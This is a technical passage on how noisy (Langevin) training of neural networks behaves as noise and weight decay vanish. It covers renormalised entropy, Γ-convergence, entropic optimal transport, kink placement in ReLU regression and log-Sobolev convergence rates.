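where the modified Bessel function K₀ is the value of the integral. Only the product βλ appears. The table takes uv = 1 exactly, which is accurate for large β.

| βλ | λ, if β = 10,000 | Standard deviation of a | Larger weight over smaller, at one standard deviation |
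|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 | 250 |

If λ stays fixed while β grows, a becomes Gaussian with variance 1/(4βλ), and the distribution concentrates on the two balanced points u = v = ±√(1 − λ), provided λ < 1. Letting λ go to zero afterwards gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the minimisers of the loss with the smallest norm. The limit is the same if λ goes to zero as β grows, as long as βλ still goes to infinity. If βλ stays fixed, the distribution of a never narrows, however small the noise becomes. If βλ goes to zero, a spreads almost uniformly over a range of about ±½ log(2/(βλ)), which widens without limit.

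So the minimiser selected by vanishing noise is not defined for this network until one specifies how the weight decay λ behaves as β goes to infinity. The output depends less on this choice. If λ stays fixed, uv tends to 1 − λ. If λ goes to zero, uv tends to 1 however fast λ falls, and the speed affects only how the product is split between u and v.

### Removing weight decay at a fixed temperature

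The same network and coordinates open the analysis in Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*. They follow the function f that a network computes, instead of its weights. If ℓ(f) is the loss, its Gibbs distribution is proportional to

exp(−βℓ(f)) × Z_f(βλ),

where Z_f(βλ) is the integral of exp(−(βλ/2)‖θ‖²) over all the weights that compute f. They compare two orders of limits. Taking T to zero first, and then λ, selects the function with the smallest weight norm among those of lowest loss. For a linear network W = UVᵀ with square matrices, this is the solution W with the smallest sum of singular values, a known result that favours low rank.

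If λ goes to zero at a fixed temperature, Z_f usually diverges. Dividing it by a factor that depends on βλ but not on f removes the divergence. The logarithm of what remains is the renormalised entropy, a preference among functions that persists even as the weights grow without bound. In the two-weight network, Z_f is K₀(βλ|w|), which for small βλ is log(1/(βλ)) plus bounded terms. After division by the logarithm, this tends to 1 for every w, so there is no preference. The product w becomes Gaussian around 1 with variance T, even though u and v have no limiting distribution. Portilheiro and colleagues obtain the same result for diagonal networks, in which each coefficient is a product of its own separate weights.

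Linear networks with square matrices do show a preference. For 2 × 2 matrices, the extra factor is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q, which is large when W shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero. The factor for the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01 is 3.8 times the factor for the identity. The loss factor exp(−βℓ) multiplies the extra factor, so the preference matters less at low temperature.

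For ReLU networks, Portilheiro and colleagues prove that if a region of positive volume in weight space computes the zero function, and scaling up any other function makes the loss grow without bound, then the probability of the zero function goes to one as λ goes to zero. They call this neural heat death. When λ is small, weight decay allows typical weights of size 1/√(βλ). At that size, a network that computes a nonzero function has enormous outputs and loss, whereas one that computes zero has the same moderate loss however large its weights are.

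The one-neuron network f(x) = u·max(0, vx), with x = y = 1 and the same loss, shows the scale of λ involved. When v is negative, the output is zero and the loss is ½, so these weights have total mass exp(−β/2) π/(βλ). The weights with positive v have mass of about √(2π/β) K₀(βλ), which grows only logarithmically as λ falls. At β = 20 the probability of a dead neuron is 2 per cent at λ = 10⁻⁴, 54 per cent at 10⁻⁶ and 99 per cent at 10⁻⁸. Cooling at fixed βλ makes a dead neuron less likely, because the mass of the dead weights contains the factor exp(−β/2). Heat death in this example therefore requires λ to be about as small as exp(−β/2). With M weights, however, the dead mass grows like (βλ)^(−M/2), so heat death can occur at much stronger weight decay in larger networks.

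Training without weight decay has no equilibrium, but for diagonal networks Portilheiro and colleagues prove that it agrees with training to equilibrium and then letting λ go to zero. If the loss is convex in the coefficients and grows at infinity, the weights under unregularised Langevin dynamics at a late time t have nearly the Gibbs distribution for weight decay 1/(2t). Diffusion over a time t acts like a Gaussian prior of variance about 2Tt. In the two-weight network with T = 0.01, training for a time of 5,000 corresponds to βλ ≈ 0.01, so the weights typically differ by a factor of 20. The proved error bound shrinks only like 1/√(log t), so halving it requires raising t to the fourth power.

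Their simulations go beyond the theorem, all at T = 0.2 and from random starting weights.

- For diagonal networks with two coefficients, 512 runs without weight decay approached the predicted distribution by time 1,000 and hardly changed up to 10,000.
- For a 4 × 4 linear network, the smallest singular values in 2,048 runs drifted towards zero, as the renormalised entropy predicts. A Gibbs distribution over W that leaves this entropy out did not fit.
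- For a ReLU network with three hidden layers of three neurons and 24 weights in all, the share of dead networks among 512 unregularised runs rose towards one by time 320, while the average loss increased. With weight decay between 0.003 and 0.1, the final share matched the Gibbs prediction.

The theorem does not cover the last two cases. Portilheiro and colleagues conjecture that their proof extends to linear networks. They are less sure about ReLU networks, where the agreement was seen only in simulations of one very small model. They also leave open what the renormalised entropy is for other architectures, and what happens under the noise of SGD. Ziyin and colleagues showed that SGD noise balances the weights of the two-weight network even without weight decay.

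## Vanishing noise in wide networks

At low temperature, the Gibbs distribution of a finite network concentrates on the weights with the lowest energy, because the energy function stays fixed as β grows. In an infinitely wide network, the energy Ψ of each neuron depends on the distribution of all the neurons, which changes with β. Ψ can flatten as fast as β grows, so Laplace's principle does not determine where the neurons end up.

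The objective G, the loss plus weight decay as a function of ρ, stays fixed. The distribution ρ_T minimises the free energy F_T = G − T × H, where H is the entropy. As T goes to zero, does ρ_T approach a minimiser of G, and if there are several, which one?

### Γ-convergence

F_T does not converge to G at every distribution. A point mass has infinite free energy at every positive temperature, however small its G. Γ-convergence (gamma-convergence) allows for this. F_T Γ-converges to G if two conditions hold for every ρ:

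- whenever distributions approach ρ as T → 0, their free energies F_T end up no lower than G(ρ);
- some distributions approach ρ with free energies F_T that end up no higher than G(ρ).

Here "approach" means weak convergence. Suppose ρ_T approaches some ρ₀ along a sequence of temperatures. For any competitor ρ, the distributions from the second condition have free energy at least that of ρ_T, which by the first condition is at least G(ρ₀) in the limit. Hence G(ρ₀) ≤ G(ρ), so ρ₀ minimises G.

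*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* proves both conditions for the free energy G + T × KL(ρ‖π), where G is the loss alone and π is a fixed prior. The first follows directly because relative entropy is never negative and the neurons' bounded outputs make the loss weakly continuous.

For the second condition, the proof blurs ρ by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each neuron's weights. The blurred distribution is a mixture of shifted Gaussians, so by concavity its entropy is at least that of one Gaussian. That entropy is D log s plus a constant, where D is the number of weights per neuron. The prior adds only a bounded amount if ρ has a finite second moment, so the penalty is at most T × (D log(1/s) + C). With s proportional to √T, both the blur and the penalty vanish as T → 0. The loss at ρ_T therefore tends to its infimum, and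 every limit point of ρ_T minimises the loss.

With a fixed weight decay λ instead of a prior, the entropy term can have either sign. Mei and colleagues control it with half of the weight decay:

F_T(ρ) ≥ ½R(ρ) + (λ/4) ∫‖θ‖² ρ(dθ) − T [1 + D log(8πT/λ)].

The last term vanishes with T, so the argument still works.

Chizat turns the blurring into a rate. If the gradient of Ψ changes at a rate of at most L, a blur with s² = T/L gives

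lowest F_T − lowest G ≤ (DT/2) log(L/(2πT)).

The printed constants are for D = 1, but the same steps give this form. The linear neurons φ = θx from earlier attain the bound, with L = λ. At λ = 0.1 and β = 100, the difference is 0.0023.

### Limit points may not exist

The theorem concerns limit points, and ρ_T may have none. For example, with neurons φ = tanh(θ)x, one training example x = y = 1, and a fixed prior, the loss has infimum zero, but a network approaches it only as its weights go to infinity. As T falls, the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without bound. Proofs of this kind therefore also need equi-coercivity, which confines distributions of bounded free energy to a compact set. *Extending Mean-Field Variational Inference via Entropic Regularization* (2024) proves this for a method of approximate Bayesian inference. In wide networks, a fixed positive weight decay is enough,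 because the inequality of Mei and colleagues bounds the second moment of ρ_T.

Bounded outputs matter too. Take the squared neurons φ = θ²x from earlier, with x = y = 1 and λ = 0.1. Their output is the second moment v of ρ. The objective is

G = ½(1 − v)² + 0.05v,

which is lowest, at 0.049, when v = 0.95. Put a fraction ε of the neurons at √(0.95/ε) and the rest at zero. Then v = 0.95 for every ε. As ε → 0, however, the distribution converges weakly to a point mass at zero, where G = 0.5. The first condition of Γ-convergence fails, because a vanishing share of the neurons carries the whole output to infinity. Chizat's results likewise exclude unbounded neurons in general. They allow squared ones if weight decay is strong enough, which in this example means λ > 2.

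### Low temperature without point masses

Although the general theorem does not cover squared neurons, their Gibbs equation gives the low-temperature limit directly. For a target y, the variance v of the Gaussian ρ_T solves

2v² + (λ − 2y)v = 1/β.

The table extends the earlier values for y = 1 to lower temperatures and stronger weight decay.

| β | λ = 0.1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
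| 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.071 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.9501 | 0.0071 | 0.0001 |
| limit | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As the noise vanishes, all the neurons collapse to zero if λ ≥ 2y, because weight decay outweighs the data. For λ = 0.1, their standard deviation tends to 0.97. The energy of one neuron is Ψ = θ²/(2βv), up to a constant, so its curvature is 0.75 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 10 and 0.0105 at β = 100. For large β, the curvature falls in proportion to 1/β, and βΨ approaches a fixed function.

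Every distribution with second moment 0.95 minimises G. Examples are two equal point masses at ±0.975, a uniform distribution between −1.69 and 1.69, and a Gaussian. As the noise vanishes, the minimiser of the entropy-regularised objective converges to the Gaussian, because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with that second moment.

Letting T go to zero after training has converged gives a different result from training at T = 0. Without noise, each weight follows dθ/dt = −2(v − 0.95)θ, which multiplies all the weights by a common factor, so a uniform starting distribution stays uniform and a pair of point masses stays a pair of point masses.

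*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a richer model. When training examples are few relative to the size of the network, the loss has many global minimisers. Predictions under Langevin dynamics then stay random as the temperature goes to zero, and the end point of noiseless training depends strongly on the starting weights. With many examples, the zero-temperature limit of Langevin dynamics without weight decay agrees with the limit of noiseless training as its weight decay goes to zero.

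### Why the greatest entropy wins

The rule holds whenever some minimiser of G has finite entropy. Let ρ° be the minimiser with the greatest entropy. There is only one, since the minimisers form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave. Because ρ_T minimises the free energy,

G(ρ_T) − T H(ρ_T) ≤ G(ρ°) − T H(ρ°).

But G(ρ_T) ≥ G(ρ°), so H(ρ_T) ≥ H(ρ°) at every temperature. With fixed weight decay and bounded neurons, ρ_T has limit points as T → 0, and each of them minimises G. Entropy cannot jump down in the limit when second moments stay bounded, so each limit point has entropy at least H(ρ°). Every limit point is therefore ρ°, so ρ_T converges to ρ°.

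The lower bound on the free-energy gap from the section on wide networks, T × KL(ρ‖ρ_T) ≤ F_T(ρ) − F_T(ρ_T), adds a rate. Applied to ρ = ρ°, it gives

KL(ρ°‖ρ_T) ≤ H(ρ_T) − H(ρ°),

and the right-hand side goes to zero. It also shows how accurately training must minimise the free energy to find ρ°. If the gap is much smaller than T, the relative entropy between the trained distribution and ρ_T is small. A gap proportional to T is not enough. For the squared neurons, the uniform distribution has the wrong shape at every temperature, yet its free energy exceeds the minimum by only about 0.18T, the difference between the two entropies times T.

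Most work on this selection problem comes from optimal transport, which seeks the plan that moves one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. A plan specifies how much mass goes from each source to each destination. The entropic version adds ε times the relative entropy between the plan and one that pairs sources and destinations at random. As in a wide network, the result is a convex objective plus an entropy term whose coefficient vanishes.

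For finitely many sources and destinations, *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives the same rule, that the entropic plan converges to the optimal plan with the greatest entropy. *The entropic regularization of the Monge problem on the real line* (2017) extends this rule to continuous distributions if some optimal plan has finite entropy. The proof applies Γ-convergence a second time, to the excess cost divided by ε. If no optimal plan has finite entropy, this ratio goes to infinity, and the paper does not determine which plan is selected.

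### When every minimiser has infinite negative entropy

For ordinary two-layer networks with fixed weight decay, no minimiser has finite entropy. Each neuron has the form φ = aσ(w·x + b). For given w and b, the energy Ψ is a quadratic function of a with leading term (λ/2)a², so it has a single minimum in a. All neurons in a minimiser of G lie where Ψ is lowest, so there is at most one a for each w and b. The set of such neurons has no volume, so the entropy is −∞ for any activation σ. This argument does not apply to the squared neurons, because their loss term can cancel the weight decay exactly.

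If G has only one minimiser, ρ_T converges to it anyway. The linear neurons, for instance, collapse to a point mass at y/(1 + λ). If there are several, a finer comparison of entropies can decide between them. Suppose the energy is a fixed function with two equally deep wells of curvature k_A and k_B, a special case in which G is linear in ρ. With a share p of the neurons in well A, the best entropy is, up to a constant,

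−½ log β − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) − ½ [p log k_A + (1 − p) log k_B].

The first term diverges but is the same for every p. The remaining terms are largest when the two shares are proportional to 1/√k_A and 1/√k_B, which is Hwang's formula from the previous section.

There may also be no limit at all. Let one well have the energy 2θ² and the other

θ² (2 + sin(log log(1/|θ|))),

where θ is the distance from the bottom of the well. The effective curvature of the second well keeps changing as the neurons settle closer to its bottom, so its share of them swings for ever between 45 and 59 per cent. This is a mathematical curiosity, since each swing requires log β to grow about 23-fold.

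Gwóźdź (2026), in *Entropic optimal transport need not select a zero-temperature limit*, proves that the same failure to converge can occur in optimal transport, even on a compact space with a Lipschitz cost. In the construction, two different plans have zero cost. Near them the cost takes small positive values at widely separated scales, and a factor in these values alternates from one scale to the next. As ε falls, the entropic plan keeps shifting between mixtures of the two plans. For one choice of constants, the formulas give one limit point with weight 0.46 on the first plan and another with weight 0.52.

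Gwóźdź also shows that the limit points always form a connected set, so the entropic plan either converges or has a continuum of limit points. The proof uses only compactness and the continuity of the minimiser in ε, so it also applies to wide networks with bounded neurons and fixed weight decay.

Convergence holds for some natural costs. *Entropic selection for optimal transport on the line with distance cost* (2025) identifies the selected plan on the line, even when every optimal plan has infinite relative entropy. For the Euclidean distance in several dimensions, *Entropic regularization of Monge's problem* (2026) proves that the whole family of minimisers converges to one plan as ε → 0. It also shows that approximate minimisers converge to the same plan if their error is much smaller than ε, but can converge to a different one if the error is proportional to ε. No comparable theorem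 covers general two-layer networks.

### Fixed weight decay and fixed prior

Papers use "vanishing noise" for two different limits. Mei and colleagues keep the weight decay λ fixed while T goes to zero. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* keeps the prior fixed while T goes to zero. If the prior is Gaussian with variance s₀², Tzen and Raginsky's conversion between the two free energies gives λ = T/s₀² in the notation used here, so λ also goes to zero.

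The Gibbs distribution of the linear neurons has mean y/(1 + λ) and variance T/λ. The table gives the limits for y = 1.

| Weight decay as T → 0 | Mean weight | Variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.909 | 0 |
| λ = √T | 1 | 0 |
| λ = T/s₀² (fixed prior) | 1 | s₀² |
| λ = T² | 1 | infinite |

The output equals the mean weight, so in the last three rows the network fits the data exactly. With fixed weight decay, the output stays biased, but the neurons become identical as the noise vanishes. With a fixed prior, the neurons keep the full spread of the prior however small the noise is.

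With fixed λ, the limit minimises the loss plus weight decay, and entropy only breaks ties. If the prior π is fixed instead, the limit minimises the loss alone, and the smallest relative entropy to π breaks ties. The proof is the same, with KL(ρ‖π) in place of −H. It also shows that limit points exist, because KL(ρ_T‖π) is at most its value at the selected distribution, and distributions with bounded relative entropy to π form a compact set.

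The finite-entropy case is also much more common with a fixed prior. There is then no weight decay to force the neurons onto a set of zero volume, so any smooth distribution of neurons that fits all the training data minimises the loss. If such a distribution exists, the loss at ρ_T is much smaller than T when T is small, because it is at most T times the difference between the relative entropies of the selected distribution and ρ_T, and that difference goes to zero with T.

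Weight decay may also vanish faster than the noise, but not arbitrarily fast. In the present notation, Tzen and Raginsky prove that

R(ρ_T) ≤ inf over ρ of [R(ρ) + λ∫‖θ‖² ρ(dθ)] + TD log(1 + 2κ/λ),

where κ depends on bounds on the target and the neurons. If λ → 0, the risk tends to its infimum as long as T log(1/λ) also goes to zero. Tzen and Raginsky state the limit of the free energy for any combination in which T → 0, but this extra condition is necessary. Take neurons φ = exp(−θ²)x, which respond only when θ is near zero, with x = y = 1 and λ = exp(−β). The entropy then favours a distribution so wide that moving a fraction p of the neurons to zero costs a free energy of about p/2, even in the limit. Minimising ½(1 − p)² + p/2 gives p = ½, so the output tends to ½ instead of 1.

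## ReLU regression at low temperature

For a wide network with fixed weight decay, no general theorem identifies the limit of ρ* as the noise vanishes, but the function the network computes can still have a recognisable shape. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, work out this shape for regression with a single input. They fit n data points with a network of neurons a·max(0, wx + b), using the squared loss, weight decay on a, w and b, and injected Gaussian noise.

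Each neuron is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a straight line on the other, so a network of N neurons is piecewise linear with up to N kinks. But an infinitely wide network at positive temperature has a smooth output. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that as β grows, the curvature of this output disappears except near a few points, whose number depends on n.

### Truncating and smoothing the ReLU

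ReLU neurons violate the boundedness conditions under which Mei and colleagues prove that a Gibbs minimiser exists, and this can make the partition function infinite. Take one example at x = 0 with error r = f(0) − y. For b > 0 the energy of a neuron is

Ψ = r·a·b + (λ/2)(a² + w² + b²).

If |r| is at least λ, there is a direction in which Ψ does not grow, and exp(−βΨ) has an infinite integral. A network that outputs zero meets this condition when λ = 0.1 and y = 1.

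Shevchenko and colleagues therefore clip a and w at ±m and let the ReLU level off once it reaches m², so no neuron's output exceeds 2m³. The Gibbs form then applies. Mei and colleagues' convergence theorem also requires smooth derivatives, so Shevchenko and colleagues replace the corner of the ReLU with the softplus function log(1 + e^(τz))/τ, where τ controls sharpness and is unrelated to temperature. The softplus approaches the ReLU as τ grows. They let τ go to infinity first, and then β and m together.

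### Curvature at a point

The slope of a neuron's output changes by a|w| at its kink. The density of neurons with weights a and w and a kink at x is |w| ρ*(a, w, −wx) per unit of length, since b = −wx there. Multiplying the two and integrating gives the second derivative of the network's output:

f″(x) = ∬ a w² ρ*(a, w, −wx) da dw.

Truncation adds an error of order 1/(mλ). The curvature at x thus depends only on neurons whose kink lies at x.

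Write rᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)/n for the scaled error on example i. A neuron with its kink at x and w > 0 is active only on the examples to the right of x, so its energy is

Ψ = (λ/2) [a² + 2S₊aw + (1 + x²)w²], with S₊(x) = (1/λ) Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − x),

where the sum runs over the examples with xᵢ > x. Completing the square gives

Ψ = (λ/2) [(a + S₊w)² + Q₊w²], with Q₊(x) = 1 + x² − S₊(x)².

Where Q₊(x) is positive, exp(−βΨ) is a Gaussian in a and w, and the integral for f″ is finite without truncation. Where Q₊(x) is zero or negative, the energy does not confine the weights in one direction, and only the truncation keeps the integral finite. A second function, Q₋(x), is defined in the same way for neurons with w < 0, using the examples to the left of x.

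### The bound and its conditions

Powers of β and λ explain the size of the curvature. At a point where both quadratics are well above zero, the integral of |a|w² exp(−βΨ) is of order (βλ)^(−5/2). The partition function is at least of order β^(−3/2) λ^(−3/4). Their ratio is 1/(βλ^(7/4)). The full bound, once the smoothing is gone, is

|f″(x)| ≤ C × [1/(mλ) + 1/(βλ^(7/4) q(x)²)],

where q(x) is at most 1 and is a lower bound for both quadratics at x. It can be small only near a few points, and there it is at least a constant times the squared distance. The second term is therefore at most of order 1/(βλ^(7/4)δ⁴) at distance δ from these points.

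Weight decay can go to zero along with the noise, provided βλ^(7/4) goes to infinity. At β = 10,000 this product is 178 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.06 for λ = 0.001, so weak weight decay requires very little noise.

The theorem also requires m > exp(K₁β) for some constant K₁, which makes the regions where a quadratic is zero or negative very small. If such a region had length ℓ, the neurons with kinks there would spread out to the truncation level and contribute at least about ℓm²/√β to the partition function. But the partition function is at most about exp(Cβ), whatever the value of m. So ℓ is at most of order exp(K₂β)/m², which goes to zero if m grows fast enough with β.

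Even if K₁ were 1, this condition would require m above 10⁴³ at β = 100. The constants in the finite-width bound of Mei and colleagues depend on how large the neurons' outputs can be, so the theorem gives no usable estimate of the width or training time a real network needs.

### Where the kinks can be

Between two neighbouring data points, the sums in S₊ and S₋ run over fixed sets of examples, so Q₊ and Q₋ are polynomials of degree at most two. In the limit, neither can be negative over any stretch of the interval. Each can therefore touch zero either at one interior point or at one or both ends, but not both. Together, they allow at most three kinks in the closed interval. If there are three, one is in the interior and the other two are at the data points.

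Shevchenko and colleagues call a continuous piecewise linear function with this property admissible. Their main theorem is that for large βλ^(7/4) the network's output is close to an admissible function at every x. The output cannot jump or oscillate near the kinks, because its slope is at most a constant times the average squared weight, which stays bounded.

The results of Mei and colleagues extend this conclusion to finite-width networks trained by noisy SGD. The width first goes to infinity and the step size to zero, then the training time goes to infinity, and finally the noise goes to zero. The printed update omits a factor of two from the noise variance, as the 2018 paper does, but this makes no difference in this limit.

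### Two data points

Shevchenko and colleagues show that a kink can lie away from the data with only two examples, (−10, 2) and (10, 2). The horizontal line f = 2 fits both without any kinks. But at x = 0 each neuron outputs a·max(0, b), so an output of 2 there requires an average squared weight norm of at least 4. The function |x|/5 fits the data as well. It needs two equal groups of neurons with a = √0.4, w = ±√0.4 and b = 0, whose average squared norm is only 0.8. (The paper gives 0.4, but the conclusion is the same.)

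A network with weight decay need not fit the data exactly. But for λ ≤ 1, any function that is linear between the two points has a noiseless objective of at least 2λ − λ²/2, while |x|/5 has a smaller one, 0.4λ. The limit as the noise vanishes therefore cannot be linear between the two points.

The function |x|/5 is not the exact optimum either. By symmetry the two errors are equal. With p = |r|/λ,

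Q₊(x) = 1 + x² − p²(10 − x)²,

which touches zero when p² = 1/101, at x = −0.1. Q₋ touches zero at x = 0.1. The best function is flat between these points and rises linearly on either side, and an exact fit of this shape has an average squared norm of 0.796. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove that kinks can occur only at these two points.

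For this data set, one can solve the Gibbs equation numerically without truncating the neurons, because p stays below 1/√101 at every positive temperature. The table gives the curvature f″ for λ = 0.1.

| β | At x = 0 | At x = ±0.1 | At x = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 25 | 0.00000004 |

At β = 100 the function has one rounded corner around zero. At β = 10,000 its curvature has two separate peaks, and at β = 1,000,000 the function is nearly straight between them. At x = ±1 the curvature falls like β^(−3/2), faster than the 1/β in the general bound, because a growing share of the neurons have their kinks near ±0.1.

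### Simulations

In their experiments, Shevchenko and colleagues trained networks of 500 ReLU neurons on two small one-dimensional data sets, using SGD on one example at a time, without momentum. On one of the data sets they set λ = 0, used a learning rate of 1 and trained for about 50,000 passes through the data. The learned function was smooth at T = 0.005, nearly piecewise linear with one corner still rounded at T = 0.0001, and piecewise linear at T = 0. Some kinks lay away from the data points.

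On the other data set they compared four combinations of temperature and weight decay. Lower temperature again gave sharper kinks. Weight decay prevented an exact fit and moved the kinks. The plots looked identical for networks of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 neurons, and for different starting weights and orders of the examples.

As evidence, the section shows plots of the learned functions, without measured curvatures or kink counts that could test the predicted rates. The theorem does not cover the noisy runs at λ = 0, since there is no Gibbs distribution without weight decay, but these runs suggest that the learned function can still settle.

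### Kinks at the data, or as few as possible

Other results on the same kind of network place the kinks differently. *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020) studies the minimiser of a regularised objective, not the training dynamics. For one-dimensional data, it finds that the minimiser is the linear spline, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines and so has its kinks at the data points. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) studies training without noise or weight decay. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, it shows that in one regime gradient flow moves the kinks to a subset of the data points.

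Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add fresh random errors to the labels at every step of SGD. Once the network fits the data, SGD slowly reduces the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², the squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a two-layer ReLU network with an extra linear and constant term, they show that if the function changes between convex and concave more often than the data require, some change to the weights always lowers this average. The theorem is about changes of convexity, and a convex function can have many kinks, although Shevchenko and colleagues describe the result as a preference for the fewest kinks.

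Shevchenko and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their weight decay, which also penalises the offsets b. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, support this with an exact formula. If the network has a free linear term, the smallest weight penalty that can produce a function f is proportional to

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

Without the penalty on b, the factor √(1 + x²) disappears. For the four points (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the linear spline has kinks at −1 and 1, and its slope changes by 1 at each. The function |x| has one kink, at zero, where its slope changes by 2. The integral of |f″| is 2 for both, so without the factor they tie, along with many other convex functions. With the factor, the integral is 2.83 for the spline and 2 for |x|. Penalising b therefore breaks the tie in favour of a kink away from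 the data.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the exact fit with the smallest penalty is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks. It also has the fewest possible kinks unless the linear spline is strictly convex or strictly concave over six or more consecutive points. They trained networks of 200 neurons with λ = 0.001 and no free linear term. The learned function had two kinks, the minimum for their data, when b was penalised, and scattered kinks when it was not.

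The offset penalty does not fully explain the inner kinks. In the two-point example, an unpenalised linear term would remove the penalty on f = 2, so the kinks also depend on the absence of such a term. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that this term rarely changes the solution, except in extreme cases such as very few data points. Shevchenko and colleagues also saw kinks away from the data at λ = 0, where nothing penalises b. Boursier and Flammarion suggest this is because gradient steps treat offsets and other weights alike, so training may favour small offsets even without an explicit penalty.

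Noiseless training can also limit the number of kinks in other ways. For classification, *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that if a network of width r can produce the labels and the training loss falls low enough, training ends near a function with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, however many examples there are. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that if gradient descent with a large step size is stable at a solution, the weighted total variation of that solution's slope is bounded.

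### Several inputs

Liang and colleagues extend the Gibbs argument to inputs of any dimension d, where a neuron's kinks form a hyperplane. They work in (w, b) space instead of input space. The data points divide (w, b) space into sectors, and all neurons in a sector are active on the same examples. The energy is quadratic in each sector, and as the noise vanishes, neurons with nonzero w or b can remain only along a few directions.

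No two directions activate exactly the same examples, and there are at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the data into two groups, counting the split that leaves one group empty. For n points on a line, P = n, so there are at most 2n − 1 directions, exactly enough for one kink at each data point and one in each gap. For nine points in the plane, the bound is 73.

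One experiment trained a network of 1,000 neurons on nine points in the plane, without noise and with λ = 0.01, for two million steps. The neurons whose weights had not shrunk almost to zero clustered around a few directions, with each cluster less than 0.05 degrees wide. The trained network was therefore equivalent to one with only a few neurons.

The extension requires weight decay to approach a positive limit, whereas the one-dimensional theorem lets it vanish slowly. The statement about directions also assumes that the weight distributions converge in Wasserstein distance. The bound grows with the number of examples, so it does not by itself guarantee good predictions on new data.

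### What remains unproved

The theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues leaves open whether the output converges to one particular function. The admissible function may change with β, m and λ, and different sequences of temperatures could lead to different limits. Their simulations suggest a single limit, but the usual Γ-convergence argument fails for unbounded ReLU neurons. In 2026 Liang and colleagues still described the question as open, even for one input. They show only that every sequence of temperatures has a subsequence along which the function converges.

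All minimisers of the noiseless objective have the same errors on the training data, because the squared loss is strictly convex in the outputs. These errors determine Q₊ and Q₋, and therefore the possible positions of the kinks. Two minimisers could still differ in how much the slope changes at each kink.

The proof also does not show how large τ must be for a given β and m, only that the effect of the softplus vanishes as τ grows. The theorem does not cover training without noise, because the limits of long training and vanishing noise cannot be exchanged. Shevchenko and colleagues found it difficult to prove the same statement directly at T = 0, although several of their plots come from noiseless runs. They give examples with one or two kinks between neighbouring data points and leave open whether three can occur.

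## How long training takes to reach the minimiser

Most of the low-temperature results above, including the theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues on ReLU regression, let the training time go to infinity first and then remove the noise. A real run stops after a finite time, and the time it needs to get close to the Gibbs distribution depends on β and on the shape of the energy. If the energy has separate valleys, that time grows exponentially with β.

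### The log-Sobolev inequality

For a single network with a fixed energy L, the free energy of a density p exceeds its minimum by T × KL(p‖p*), where p* is the Gibbs density. Langevin dynamics lowers it at the rate ∫|J|²/p dθ, and the current J equals −Tp∇log(p/p*). The rate is therefore T² × I(p‖p*), where

I(p‖π) = ∫ p ‖∇ log(p/π)‖² dθ

is the relative Fisher information. A density π satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0 if

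KL(p‖π) ≤ I(p‖π)/(2α)

for every density p. So p cannot be far from π in relative entropy unless the ratio p/π has a steep slope somewhere that p puts mass. If p* satisfies the inequality, the free-energy gap falls at a rate of at least 2αT times its current size, and

KL(p_t‖p*) ≤ exp(−2αTt) KL(p₀‖p*).

The best such α is the log-Sobolev constant. (Some authors give this name to 1/α, so that a large constant means slow convergence.)

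A Gaussian of variance v has α = 1/v. For the energy kθ²/2, the Gibbs variance is 1/(βk), so α = βk and the decay rate 2αT is 2k at every temperature. The Bakry–Émery criterion guarantees a rate of at least 2k for any energy whose curvature is at least k in every direction at every point.

### The rate in a wide network

In mean-field Langevin dynamics the energy Ψ moves with the neurons, so there is no fixed target. The proximal Gibbs distribution p_ρ, into which the neurons would settle if Ψ stopped changing, takes its place. Since ∇Ψ = −T∇log p_ρ, the free energy changes at the rate

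dF/dt = −T² I(ρ_t‖p_ρ), with p_ρ taken at ρ = ρ_t.

Suppose that all proximal Gibbs distributions satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant α. Then

T² I(ρ_t‖p_ρ) ≥ 2αT² KL(ρ_t‖p_ρ) ≥ 2αT [F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*)].

The second step is the upper half of the two-sided entropy bound. Integrating over time gives

F(ρ_t) − F(ρ*) ≤ exp(−2αTt) [F(ρ₀) − F(ρ*)].

Chizat and, independently, Nitanda and colleagues proved this in 2022. Nitanda and colleagues also treat updates of finite step size. By the lower half of the entropy bound, KL(ρ_t‖ρ*) is at most the free-energy gap divided by T, so the result also bounds how far the distribution of neurons is from ρ*. Chizat adds that the squared Wasserstein distance to ρ* is at most 2/(αT) times the gap.

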